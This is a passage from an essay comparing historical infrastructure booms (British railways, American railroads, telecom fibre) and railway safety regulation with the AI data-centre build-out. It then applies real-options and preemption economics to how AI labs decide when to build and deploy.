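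Almost all the money came from individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters. They paid a deposit on each share and the rest in instalments as construction went on, so spending peaked in 1847, two years after share prices did. That year the railway companies invested £44 million, or 7.3% of GDP, while the national government's budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko estimates that the labourers building railways in 1847 outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

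Odlyzko estimates that share buyers were in effect counting on railway revenue to rise from £6 million in 1845 to £60 million by about 1850, which would have been more than a tenth of the economy. In 1852 it reached £15 million. By then the companies had invested £269 million, three times as much as in 1845. A year's revenue was only 5.6% of the money invested, so the average investor could not have earned 10% even if the trains had cost nothing to run.

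An index of railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845 and ended the decade about 65% below its peak, according to the news site Advance. Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 that her shares, first sold at £50, had once risen to £120 and were now worth £20. The decline took about four years. Construction continued throughout because companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a poor return was better than abandoning it. Even in 1850, with share prices near their lowest, the industry invested more than in any year before 1845.

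Economic historians disagree about how foolish the investors were. Odlyzko thinks they could have used simple arithmetic and published figures to see that the new lines would be unprofitable. Gareth Campbell argued in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) that share prices made sense given the dividends companies were about to pay, but that investors failed to foresee how soon those dividends would fall. Campbell and John Turner also studied lists of people who signed up for shares, and concluded that naive investors played a smaller part than is commonly believed. Both accounts fit a market in which few people asked how much traffic each line would get once all the others had opened.

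Investors also had a recent success to look back on. A smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s seemed to end in failure, but within a few years its lines were doing well, and those who had ignored the sceptics had made money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, calls the boom wildly speculative but profitable for investors. Relative to the economy, it cost as much as a $2 trillion project would in the modern United States.

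The enthusiasts of 1845 were roughly right about how big the railways would become, but they expected the growth decades too early. They imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and Britain's network peaked at about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s. Revenue passed the £60 million they forecast well before that peak, and reached £109 million in 1905. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment that arrives fifty years late loses more than nine-tenths of its value.

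### America's railroads and the panic of 1873

American companies laid 35,000 miles of new track between 1866 and 1873, according to the blog The Business Engineer. Many of the western lines ran through country with few inhabitants, but their backers expected settlers to follow the track and ship their crops by rail. The federal government gave some companies land along their routes, which they could sell to settlers or borrow against.

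Railroads paid for much of their construction with bonds, many of which European investors bought. Fortune (2026) reports that companies built duplicate lines, and that barely 100 of about 350 railroads were paying dividends by the autumn of 1872. Jay Cooke, the best-known banker of the boom, had sold the Union's bonds during the Civil War. His bank agreed to finance the Northern Pacific, a line from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. When the bank couldn't sell enough of the railroad's bonds, it lent the company money itself, and it failed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

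According to EconoFact, there were more railroad bonds for sale than investors wanted to buy, so companies that depended on new borrowing went bankrupt. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that more than 100 railroads failed and a five-year depression followed. The prices of American shares, most of them in railroads, fell by nearly half between 1873 and 1877. The trains mostly kept running because courts appointed receivers to operate bankrupt lines while creditors argued over them. The Northern Pacific reached the coast ten years after Cooke's bank failed.

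In The Hustle's *What happens when the AI bubble pops?*, the historian John Turner argues that technology bubbles tend to do less damage than others because they leave something useful behind. William Quinn, who wrote *Boom and Bust* with him, adds that a burst bubble need not devastate the economy. But the damage also depends heavily on who lent the money. In the panic of 1873, the railroads were useful, but their failure brought down banks and businesses that had never invested in them. The depression that followed had other causes too, including a stock market crash in Vienna that May.

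### The telecom boom

A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, just as millions of people were going online for the first time. New companies raced to bury fibre-optic cable between cities. Many of them relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days.

The claim was roughly true briefly, around 1995 and 1996. UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks and soon became part of the telephone company WorldCom. Its executives kept repeating the claim for years, and the US Commerce Department included it in a 1998 report. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, then researchers at AT&T, estimated at the time that traffic was doubling only about once a year.

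Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows 8-fold in three years. A company that built for three years of the faster growth but got the slower growth would have had about 250 times the capacity it needed. Rivals could see that their own traffic was growing more slowly, but they couldn't see WorldCom's, so they could easily conclude that they were losing customers and had to build faster.

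Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks in the United States cost about $100 billion. European phone companies spent about as much at auctions for the right to use mobile frequencies. Much of the money was borrowed, and some of it came from the companies that sold the equipment. Lucent, an equipment maker, agreed in 1998 to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young phone company that used such loans to buy from Lucent. Lucent could report these sales as revenue before Winstar had earned the money to pay for them. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, leaving Lucent with large losses. Lucent's shares fell from more than $80 in late 1999 to less than a dollar three years later.

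The Nasdaq index, where many telecom and internet companies traded, fell 77%, and The Hustle reports that nearly 5,000 companies went under. Telecom companies owed a combined $1 trillion or so by the time they crashed. WorldCom, which had invented billions of dollars in profits, went bankrupt in July 2002, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

For years afterwards, phone companies used only a single-digit percentage of the fibre strands in the ground. That figure overstates the waste, because most of a cable's cost is digging the trench, and extra strands add little. Engineers had also learned to send many colours of light down one strand, so companies needed fewer strands for the same traffic. New owners bought many of the networks for a fraction of their original cost, and later used them to carry video and other online services. FA Magazine (2025) observes that nobody dug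 up the fibre, just as nobody had torn up the railway tracks. It also says that the builders of such networks all went bust, which is too strong, because the London and North Western Railway was still in business at the end of 1849, with its shares down about 55%.

### Brakes, signals and couplings

Unused fibre hardly endangers anyone, so the evidence about safety comes from the railways. On early railways, a signalman kept trains apart by waiting a set number of minutes after one left before sending the next, without knowing whether the first had broken down around the bend. The block system divided the line into sections and let only one train into each at a time, with signalmen using the telegraph to report when a section was clear. Interlocking connected the levers in a signal box so that a signalman couldn't show a clear signal while the points were set for a collision.

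Stopping a train was also difficult. Early trains had brakes on the locomotive and on a few carriages with their own brakemen. A continuous brake let the driver brake every carriage. An automatic one also came on by itself when a train broke in two.

British companies had all of these inventions by the 1870s but adopted them unevenly. They objected to the cost, and some managers argued that safety machinery would make drivers and signalmen careless. They also disagreed about which brake was best. A royal commission tested several designs near Newark in 1875, but companies still chose incompatible ones. Inspectors from the Board of Trade, a government department, investigated accidents and urged companies to improve. They could delay the opening of a new line, but they couldn't make a company re-equip an old one.

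On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill near Armagh, in Ireland. The crew decided to take the front half over the hill first. The train's brakes were continuous but not automatic, so the rear carriages lost them when the crew uncoupled the front half, and the hand brake at the back couldn't hold the carriages. They rolled back into the next train, which had left after the usual interval, and the collision killed 80 people, many of them children. An automatic brake would have held the carriages, and the block system would have kept the second train off the hill.

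Within three months, Parliament required the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger railways. Many English main lines already had the first two, so the law mattered most for companies that had lagged behind. In 1901, for the first time, no passenger died in a train accident in the United Kingdom. Railway workers waited longer for protection. Parliament did not give the Board of Trade wider powers over dangerous working practices until 1900, and workers continued to couple British goods wagons by hand.

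Coupling freight cars was one of the most dangerous jobs on American railways. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided a metal link into a socket, and dropped in a pin. Brakemen ran along the roofs of moving freight trains to turn brake wheels by hand. Around 1890, coupling accidents killed hundreds of workers a year and injured thousands. Eli Janney had patented an automatic coupler in 1873, and George Westinghouse had developed an automatic air brake at about the same time.

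American railroads fitted air brakes to many passenger trains in the 1870s, before any federal law required them to. Better brakes let trains run faster, and accidents to passengers were bad for business. Railroads had less reason to pay for new couplers on freight cars, because the cars travelled all over the country on other companies' lines and much of the benefit went to rivals' workers. A train with a mixture of old and new couplers could also be more dangerous than one with only the old kind. In 1887 the railroads' own engineers agreed on a standard design based on Janney's, but the agreement didn't make companies buy it.

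The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 ordered railroads that carried goods between states to fit automatic couplers, and enough power brakes for the driver to control a train without brakemen on the roof. It also stopped companies from arguing that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the danger by staying in the job. Railroads had until the start of 1898 to comply. But a financial panic began within months of the law's passage, and railroads that owned about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Companies asked for more time, and the regulator extended the deadline to August 1900. As the new couplers spread, deaths from coupling fell sharply.

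That delay shows that a shortage of money can hold up safety equipment even after a law requires it. The record can't show that the booms themselves caused accidents. Armagh happened more than forty years after the Mania, and the Safety Appliance Act came twenty years after the panic of 1873, and traffic and speeds grew greatly in between. The United States had no national accident statistics until the late 1880s, so nobody can reliably compare accident rates before, during and after the boom that ended in 1873.

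An accident during the Mania shows how hard it is to tell whether booms make railways less safe. In May 1847, the year when railway spending peaked, an iron bridge less than a year old, over the River Dee at Chester, broke under a train and killed five people. Its engineer, Robert Stephenson, was one of the best in the country, and other engineers also trusted the design, so haste may not have been to blame. The accident led to a royal commission on the use of iron in railway bridges. Booms may have made such accidents more likely by spreading untested designs quickly. They may also have helped safety, since inspectors could check a new line before it opened and companies could raise money easily. To find out, historians would need to compare accident rates at companies that expanded quickly with those at similar companies that didn't.

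### The size of the AI build-out

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, gives the most detailed comparison of AI with earlier booms. It projects that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in data centres, their chips and their power supply between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports the paper's figures for the American railroad and telecom booms. The British figure below averages Odlyzko's yearly data over the eight years from 1844, to match the length of the AI projection.

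| Boom | Years | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–1851 | 3.8% |
| American railroads | 1870–1890 | 2.24% |
| American telecom and fibre | 1996–2003 | 1.10% |
| American AI build-out (projected) | 2025–2032 | 3.63% |

The AI build-out would be larger than any earlier American boom in the paper, but about the same size as the Railway Mania. Whether it exceeds the American railroad boom depends on what each figure includes. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips and servers, which make up about two-thirds of the cost of a data centre campus. Without them, the AI build-out would average about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure.

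Most of the AI investment also hasn't happened yet. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimated AI-related investment at about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Juniewicz's method differs from Van Nieuwerburgh's and counts only computer spending above the earlier trend, but investment would still have to rise several-fold to match the projection. Van Nieuwerburgh already assumes that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of their planned data centres by 2032 and never finish another 227 gigawatts. Railway companies in the Mania also left many approved lines unbuilt.

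### Who pays, and whether customers will come

At first the largest technology companies could pay for the AI build-out from their profits, which made it different from both railway booms. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet raised their combined investment from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which for the first time would exceed the cash their businesses bring in. The companies increasingly cover the difference with leases, loans from private funds and other outside money.

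Meta's Hyperion data centre, for example, is expected to cost about $30 billion. According to the March draft by Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and the joint venture then borrowed $27 billion. The debt isn't in Meta's accounts, though Meta will rent the building and has guaranteed part of its value if it leaves. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports the paper's estimate that this arrangement will cost over $5 billion more in interest than ordinary borrowing by Meta would. Britain had a similar experience in the 1860s, when investors financed about as much new railway track as in the 1840s. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) attributes that boom to financial innovations, opaque accounting and looser regulation.

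The more AI companies and their landlords borrow, the more a crash would resemble 1873 rather than the 1840s, when the losses fell mainly on shareholders. The comparison is imperfect for a company as large as Meta, which can pay its rent from advertising profits, whereas the Northern Pacific relied almost entirely on selling bonds and land. The danger is greater for projects that depend on a young AI company to pay the rent.

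The build-out also depends on very large numbers of paying customers. To earn a 10% return, it would need to bring in $3.7 trillion a year by 2032, or roughly 9% of GDP. Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, quotes Van Nieuwerburgh comparing this with the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is about $100 billion and would have to grow by roughly 80% a year to reach that total. Other companies also earn money from AI, so the two labs needn't grow that fast. The target is still close to the share of the economy that investors in the Railway Mania expected railways to take. Railway revenue would have had to grow tenfold in about six years to reach that share, but it grew about two and a half times in seven.

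In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) make a more hopeful estimate, that AI infrastructure already earns 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres in service. They think this distinguishes AI from past busts, in which companies built before they had enough paying customers. But the British railways in service in 1845 also had plenty of customers, and some paid excellent dividends. Their profits encouraged people to finance thousands of miles of new line that later earned much less. Revenue from the data centres now in use is therefore weak evidence about the ones still under construction. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue would have to grow 64% a year, or almost 2.7-fold in total, to pay for the data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years.

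AI companies can adjust by cancelling chip orders before delivery. Van Nieuwerburgh still expects them to build too much capacity and its price to collapse sooner or later, as in every property cycle. The paper is less definite and says that strong growth in demand could support the build-out.

### How far the comparison holds

Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries found some 200 booms that involved a large physical build-out. Three in four ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites another study, which found that 37 of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries (about 73%) led to bubbles.

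These figures don't show that AI shares have a 75% chance of crashing. Booms that end in disaster are easier to find in the historical record than ones that gradually turn into ordinary industries, so lists of booms can easily contain too many failures. Several technologies may also have crashed in the same general panic, which would make them closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Whether a boom counts as a failure also depends on the time limit used. The British railways of the 1830s looked like a failure soon after their shares collapsed and like a success a few years later. The 58% covers only the busts, so it doesn't measure how far prices fell after the other booms.

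Even with these problems, the record suggests that a sharp fall in prices is quite likely. It gives much less support for expecting only two outcomes. Railways transformed the economy and also disappointed most of the people who bought their shares at the peak, and fibre did much the same. An investor who expected either a transformation or a financial disaster, but not both, would have been wrong.

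AI's computing equipment won't last as long as track or fibre. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment and $2.6 billion for the building and power supply. If the equipment lasts five years, the rest lasts thirty, and both lose value evenly, only about a quarter of the original value would remain after five years without enough customers. A railway line that lasted fifty years would still have nine-tenths. Railways and fibre networks could still be used when demand caught up, but a data centre would need new chips first.

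Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that investors lost but society gained after earlier busts, and warns that this may not happen with AI. One reason to worry is that chips age quickly. But a crash would also leave behind trained models, research results and experienced engineers, which can be copied or hired far more cheaply than a railway can be rebuilt. A surplus of chips would also disappear sooner than a surplus of track, because chips age faster.

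Railways and telecom networks endangered far fewer people than some AI researchers fear AI could. A train crash harmed the people on or near the train, mostly the company's own passengers and workers. After 1846, British families could claim damages from a company whose negligence had killed a relative. Companies therefore paid for part of the harm they caused, but many still put off buying brakes and signals they knew would save lives. A lab that endangered the whole world by rushing would pay for a much smaller share of the harm, so it would have less financial reason to be careful than the railways had.

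Railway safety also improved largely by trial and error. Engineers studied each wreck, inspectors published reports, and Parliament finally acted after Armagh. This worked, though slowly, because each accident was small enough for everyone else to learn from it. Many of the AI failures that labs deal with are also small, and the same method can work for those, but not for a disaster so large that nobody is left to pass laws in response.

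## Build now or wait: the value of keeping a choice open

The net present value rule compares building with never building, but most companies can also wait and decide later. Economists call this a real option, meaning the right, but not the duty, to make, delay, expand or abandon an investment that is hard to reverse. The name comes from financial options, which are contracts that let their owner buy or sell a share at a fixed price. For a lab that expects AI either to succeed hugely or to disappoint, the option to wait can be worth more than a project that looks profitable today.

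### When waiting beats building

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that the standard rule, to invest whenever the expected return exceeds the cost, is wrong when a company can't recover its spending, doesn't know the payoff and doesn't have to decide yet. A steel plant, for example, can only make steel, so if demand for steel falls, other steel companies won't pay much for the plant. AI chips have a similar problem, because a lab would most want to sell them when AI had disappointed other buyers too.

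Recall the build-out that costs 100 and pays 500 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 20, for a net present value of 64. Suppose that everyone will know the outcome in a year, that the cost will still be 100 and that the discount rate is 10%. A lab that waits will build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.3 × (500 − 100) / 1.1 = 109

The difference of 45 is the option value of waiting. Pindyck counts the lost choice, worth 109, as part of the cost of building now, which brings the full cost to 100 + 109 = 209. This is more than the expected payoff of 164.

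The option to wait also raises the probability of success a lab needs before it should build. If the lab could find out for certain in a year whether it would succeed, it should build now only if that probability is above 69%, compared with one in six if it couldn't wait.

The three labs compared earlier, which all valued the build-out at 64, no longer agree once they can wait:

| Belief about the build-out | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
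|---|---|---|
| Two-peaked | 64 | 109 |
| Mostly in the middle | 64 | 80 |
| Certain | 64 | 58 |

A lab that is certain of a payoff of 164 learns nothing by waiting and gets its profit a year later. The lab with the two-peaked belief gains the most from waiting, because it is the most likely to discover that it shouldn't build at all.

But uncertainty alone doesn't make waiting worthwhile; the lab must also expect to resolve enough of it by waiting. Suppose a year of news would only raise the probability of success to 45% or lower it to 15%, with equal chances, and the lab then had to decide whether to build. It would build after good news, for an expected profit of 136, and walk away after bad news. Waiting would be worth 0.5 × 136 / 1.1 = 62, slightly less than building now.

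If it has no rivals and the cost stays the same, the lab in the example should be willing to wait up to six years for a full answer. Todd's window of roughly 2028 to 2032 falls within that limit. Someone who expects the evidence to stay ambiguous until the 2040s has little reason to delay on these grounds.

### The bad news principle

In 1980 Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, worked out which possible outcomes matter to the decision to delay. The rule in Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, is to invest only if

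cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × expected size of the mistake

Suppose that waiting a year raises the construction cost from 100 to 120, and ignore discounting. If AI succeeds, the lab that waited pays 20 more. If AI disappoints, the lab avoids a loss of 80. Waiting therefore costs 0.3 × 20 = 6 on average and saves 0.7 × 80 = 56, for a net gain of 50.

The answer would be the same if success paid 5,000 instead of 500, because the calculation doesn't use that payoff. If the news is good, the lab builds under either plan, so the two plans differ only if the news is bad. This result is usually called the "bad news principle", the name used by Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa.

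The principle is exact only if the cost of delay doesn't depend on the size of the prize. In the first version of the example, waiting delayed the whole profit by a year, which costs more when the profit is larger. Even then, success would have to pay more than about 2,150, over four times the original figure, for building now to be the better choice. So even an enormous possible payoff is a weak reason to hurry, much weaker than the danger that someone else will take it.

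### How far benefits must exceed costs

News about most investments arrives continually, and McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, derived a rule for that case. A project costs I, and its value V drifts up and down at random. The company should invest when V first reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1)

where β is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0

Here σ measures how widely the project's value swings in a year, r is the interest rate, and δ is the yearly return the company gives up by not yet owning the finished project. Bigger swings bring β closer to 1, which raises the hurdle.

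Pindyck's illustrations set r and δ at 4%. If the value typically swings by 20% a year, β is 2 and the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. Swings of 10% lower the hurdle to 1.4 times the cost, and swings of 50% raise it to 4.9 times. A larger δ makes delay more expensive, so raising δ to 8% with swings of 20% lowers the hurdle from 2 to about 1.4 times the cost. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made this approach standard with their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*.

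The formula assumes that value changes smoothly, so it fits an oil field better than a bet on AGI. But McDonald and Siegel also considered a project that might suddenly become worthless, for instance because another company releases a better product. They found that a higher chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With swings of 20% and the other figures at 4%, a 10% yearly chance of such a loss lowers the hurdle from 2 to about 1.5.

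The two-outcome example gives a similar result. If a lab that waits has a probability x of losing the good outcome to a rival, waiting is worth (1 − x) × 109, which falls below 64 once x passes 41%. The lab that expects a middling result should stop waiting once x passes 20%, because it has less to gain from the delay.

A 41% chance of losing the prize in one year is high, but smaller yearly risks add up. If the lab faced a 10% chance of losing the prize each year, it should wait at most three years for a full answer. These calculations treat the risk from the rival as fixed, although a real rival would be deciding whether to wait at the same time.

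### Paying early for the right to grow

Early spending can also create options. A lab that trains a model today gains engineers, customers and experience that it may need to build the next one. *Strategic Growth Options* (Kulatilaka and Perotti, 1998) argues that when early investment gives a company a strong advantage over its competitors, more uncertainty should make it invest more. If demand turns out high, the early investor captures a larger share of the market because competitors stay out or produce less.

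Suppose a lab can spend 30 now on a research team and a small computing cluster. Next year, once it knows the outcome, it can spend 100 on the full build-out. If it skips the early spending, it can still build next year, but it would get only two-fifths of the payoff because others would have taken the rest of the market.

For the lab with the two-peaked belief, taking the early step is worth −30 + 109 = 79 and skipping it is worth 0.3 × (200 − 100) / 1.1 = 27, so the step adds 52. It adds 41 for the lab that expects a middling result and 28 for the lab that is certain of 164. The labs rank in the same order on the value of waiting, so uncertainty raises the value of both making small early investments and waiting to make large ones.

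The lab with the two-peaked belief should pay up to 82 for this foothold, which would be most of the cost of the full project. The two theories therefore disagree partly about how much a company must spend to stay in contention. A lab can keep its place and delay the rest of its spending if a cheap research programme is enough, but if only labs with the largest models can build the next generation, the foothold requires almost the full commitment.

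The case for moving early is strongest in markets where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. Lin and Kulatilaka (2007), in *Strategic Growth Options in Network Industries*, found that when uncertainty is high in such markets, the growth opportunities created by investing early are often worth more than the option to wait. It is unclear how well this applies to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, told Patel in an early 2026 interview that AI resembles cloud computing more than Facebook. He expects high entry costs, not network effects, to leave the industry with perhaps three or four companies. A foothold would still be valuable in such an industry, but a latecomer with enough money might be able to buy one.

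### Chips, data centres and computing contracts

Some decisions in a data centre project are easier to delay than others. Amodei estimates that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two, so a lab has to commit before it knows what its customers will want. But chips and servers are most of the cost, so a company that secures land and power early and orders chips late can keep much of its option to wait.

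Contracts can also preserve or destroy that option. Suppose the lab in the example fears that chips will be sold out next year. It could pay a supplier now for the right to buy them next year at the same price, and it should prefer this to building now as long as the fee is below 45. A contract that obliges the lab to pay for five years of computing power destroys the option, because the lab must keep paying whatever it learns.

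Executives have described their reasoning in similar terms. On a July earnings call held by Google's parent company, Sundar Pichai told investors that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting" (Alphabet, 2024). He added that Google could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business, and that the equipment lasts a long time.

The second part of Pichai's argument matters more under the bad news principle. Search, YouTube and cloud customers all need computing power, so a disappointing build-out would still be useful to Google. If it were worth 85 after a failure instead of 20, building now would be as good as waiting, even with no rival. The claim about long lives is less convincing for chips. Demand has been strong since 2024, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. That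 is good evidence that Google didn't overbuild in 2024, but the decision could still have been risky when Google made it.

Fortune (2025) reports that Meta had committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028. Mark Zuckerberg said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk. He was still defending the spending in August 2026, in an essay covered in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund in plan to bring superintelligence* (2026).

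Zuckerberg's argument depends on how much a delay would reduce Meta's chance of success. A huge prize isn't enough to justify building now, since a company that builds next year may still win it. Executives also make these statements to investors whose money they want to spend, so the statements are better evidence of how companies justify the build-out than of the true odds.

Amodei emphasised the bad outcome. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could in theory order $1 trillion of computing power a year for five years to match. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, no hedge could prevent bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly computing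 bill.

Amodei was much surer about the technology than about the revenue. In the same interview, he gave roughly even odds that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and at least a 95% chance that it would come within ten. The revenue might follow one, two or conceivably five years later. A lab could be right about AGI and still go bankrupt before the revenue arrived. The Decoder quotes an earlier statement that Anthropic wanted to buy only as much computing power as it could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario, one worse than 90% of those it considered plausible.

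Patel objected that someone who really expected such a system soon should buy far more, especially if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth. Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first. He added that Anthropic was buying amounts comparable to the biggest companies' purchases, so its caution had limits.

Bankruptcy changes the example a great deal. Suppose the lab has an existing business worth 100, and a failed build-out would destroy that too. The loss after failure becomes 180 instead of 80. The value of building now falls to

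0.3 × 400 − 0.7 × 180 = −6

In that case, the lab shouldn't build now even if waiting meant it would certainly lose the prize. It should reconsider only if losing the race would also damage the business it already has. Many people at frontier labs could reasonably fear this, because customers may not stay with a lab whose models have fallen behind.

In Amodei's simplified account, a lab divides its computing power between serving customers and research. If it buys too much because it expected more customers, it can use the spare capacity for research, so it makes less money but trains better models. This makes the mistake less harmful for a lab with cash in reserve, but the extra research doesn't bring in money to pay that year's computing bill.

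### What uncertainty does to AI investment

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, simulates the world economy with a version of the two-peaked belief. A planner decides each year how much to invest in AI, which gradually automates more of people's work. The planner can be unsure how far automation will go. Several possible paths look identical at first, then some level off while one continues until AI can do every task.

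In one test in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner gave a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could automate all of them. The test also assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research. Together, the two changes lowered first-year AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The research assumption alone barely changed the figure, so uncertainty about automation seems to explain most of the fall.

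The direction of this result is more credible than its size. The first-year investment in the default run is about $25 trillion, far more than anyone has spent, and Potlogea and Ho consider the model's growth forecasts for the next few years much too high. The model also has a single planner who acts for everyone, so it leaves out labs' fear of losing to a rival.

In GATE, unlike in the build-out example, the planner finds out which path is real only by training larger systems, so it would learn nothing from a year without investment. If AI works like that, somebody has to build larger systems to find out. A single lab can still wait and learn from its competitors' spending if they publish or sell what they make.

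Labs' customers face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully now, run a limited pilot or wait. Full adoption brings immediate benefits, but the company may have to pay again to upgrade when the technology improves. A pilot costs less, and the company learns skills that it can use later with a better system.

In one of Tewari's examples, the best available AI will be 80% better next year on average, but a company that adopts now will get only a fifth of that improvement. In arbitrary units, adopting now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014 and running a pilot is worth 0.117. If the company instead got four-fifths of the improvement, adopting now would be worth 0.358 and would be the best choice.

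Faster progress can delay full adoption, because a company that buys now misses more of the later improvement. The model's numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and it represents competition between adopters only as a simple penalty for delay. Tewari also works at a firm that invests in AI. As some evidence that businesses do wait, Tewari cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. The researchers attributed the cut partly to the option to wait.

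If customers run many pilots but put off large purchases until progress slows, the technology's rapid improvement could delay the revenue that Amodei was unsure about. A lab might then see great interest in its products and still be unable to pay for the data centres it had ordered.

### Delaying a system that might do harm

McDonald and Siegel open with the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park in Florida. The government can put off the canal and still build it later, but it can't restore the park once the canal is built. It should therefore build only if the canal's benefits exceed its costs, including the loss of the park, by some margin. The same reasoning applies to deploying an AI system whose harm might be permanent.

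Suppose that a finished system would bring benefits worth 200, but that there is a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would do 5,000 of harm. Deploying it now is worth 200 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 to society. Waiting a year and learning nothing would reduce that to 91. But if safety researchers could find any flaw during the year, and the lab would then abandon a flawed system, waiting would be worth

0.98 × 200 / 1.1 = 178

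A year's delay would be worthwhile for society even if the tests had only an 11% chance of finding the flaw.

Safety research makes waiting more valuable if it will produce answers during the delay, but research that has already succeeded makes waiting less valuable. If earlier work had reduced the chance of a flaw from 2% to 0.2%, deploying now would be worth 190 and waiting for perfect tests only 181. Someone who wants labs to slow down for safety therefore needs to explain what the labs would learn in the extra time.

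A lab's own calculation can be very different if it receives all of the benefits but bears none of the harm. Deploying now would then be worth 200 to the lab, and waiting for perfect tests only 178. The lab would wait only if it expected to bear more than about 22% of the harm.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study this problem for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, many industries can adopt a more productive technology that may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. It is usually best to adopt slowly at first and then speed up. If the possible harm is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress should make adoption slower. Companies that don't pay for all the harm they cause adopt too quickly, and applying the same rule to every industry generally doesn't fully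 correct this.

The case for slow adoption is weaker if people discover dangers mainly by using the technology, since laboratory tests may miss flaws that appear only when millions of people use a system. A limited release can help with flaws that do little damage at first. Like a pilot in Tewari's model, it produces evidence while the lab can still change its mind. It doesn't help with a flaw that could cause a catastrophe on first use, or with a model whose weights the lab has published and can't recall.

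## Why fear of a rival makes labs deploy early

A lab with no competitors can wait for better evidence before it deploys a powerful AI system. If another lab might deploy first, it could lose the market by waiting. Economists study this problem as preemption, which means acting earlier than one otherwise would to keep a rival from acting first. In many of their models, preemption destroys most of the value of waiting. In a recent model about AGI, developers deploy early even though they know that doing so could ruin them all.

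### How rivals use up the value of waiting

Suppose two labs are ready to launch similar products. Because the technology is improving, the lab that launches first will earn 10 if it launches this year, 40 next year and 100 the year after. The lab that launches second will earn 10 whenever it launches. Each lab would like to launch first in the third year. But a lab that expects its rival to launch then should launch in the second year, to earn 40 instead of 10, and a rival that expects this should launch even earlier. The launch date keeps getting earlier until launching first earns no more than launching second, which here means launching right away. Each lab earns 10, although one could have earned 100.

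Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) showed that the threat of preemption equalises two companies' profits in this way, but that the result does not extend to markets with more companies. It also found that if going first brings only a small gain, both companies adopting late can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing only its own plan.

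Great uncertainty can also lead both rivals to delay. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two companies that could each start research toward the same patent. The patent's value varies randomly, and nobody knows how long a breakthrough will take. Starting first gives a company a lead, but it also gives its rival a reason to hurry, because the rival could now lose the patent at any time. Each company may therefore prefer to wait until the patent is worth much more.

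The table below applies Weeds's formulas to research that costs 100 and takes five years on average to produce a breakthrough. The interest rate is 4%, and the patent's value has no upward trend. A company with no rival would break even if it started when the patent was worth 120.

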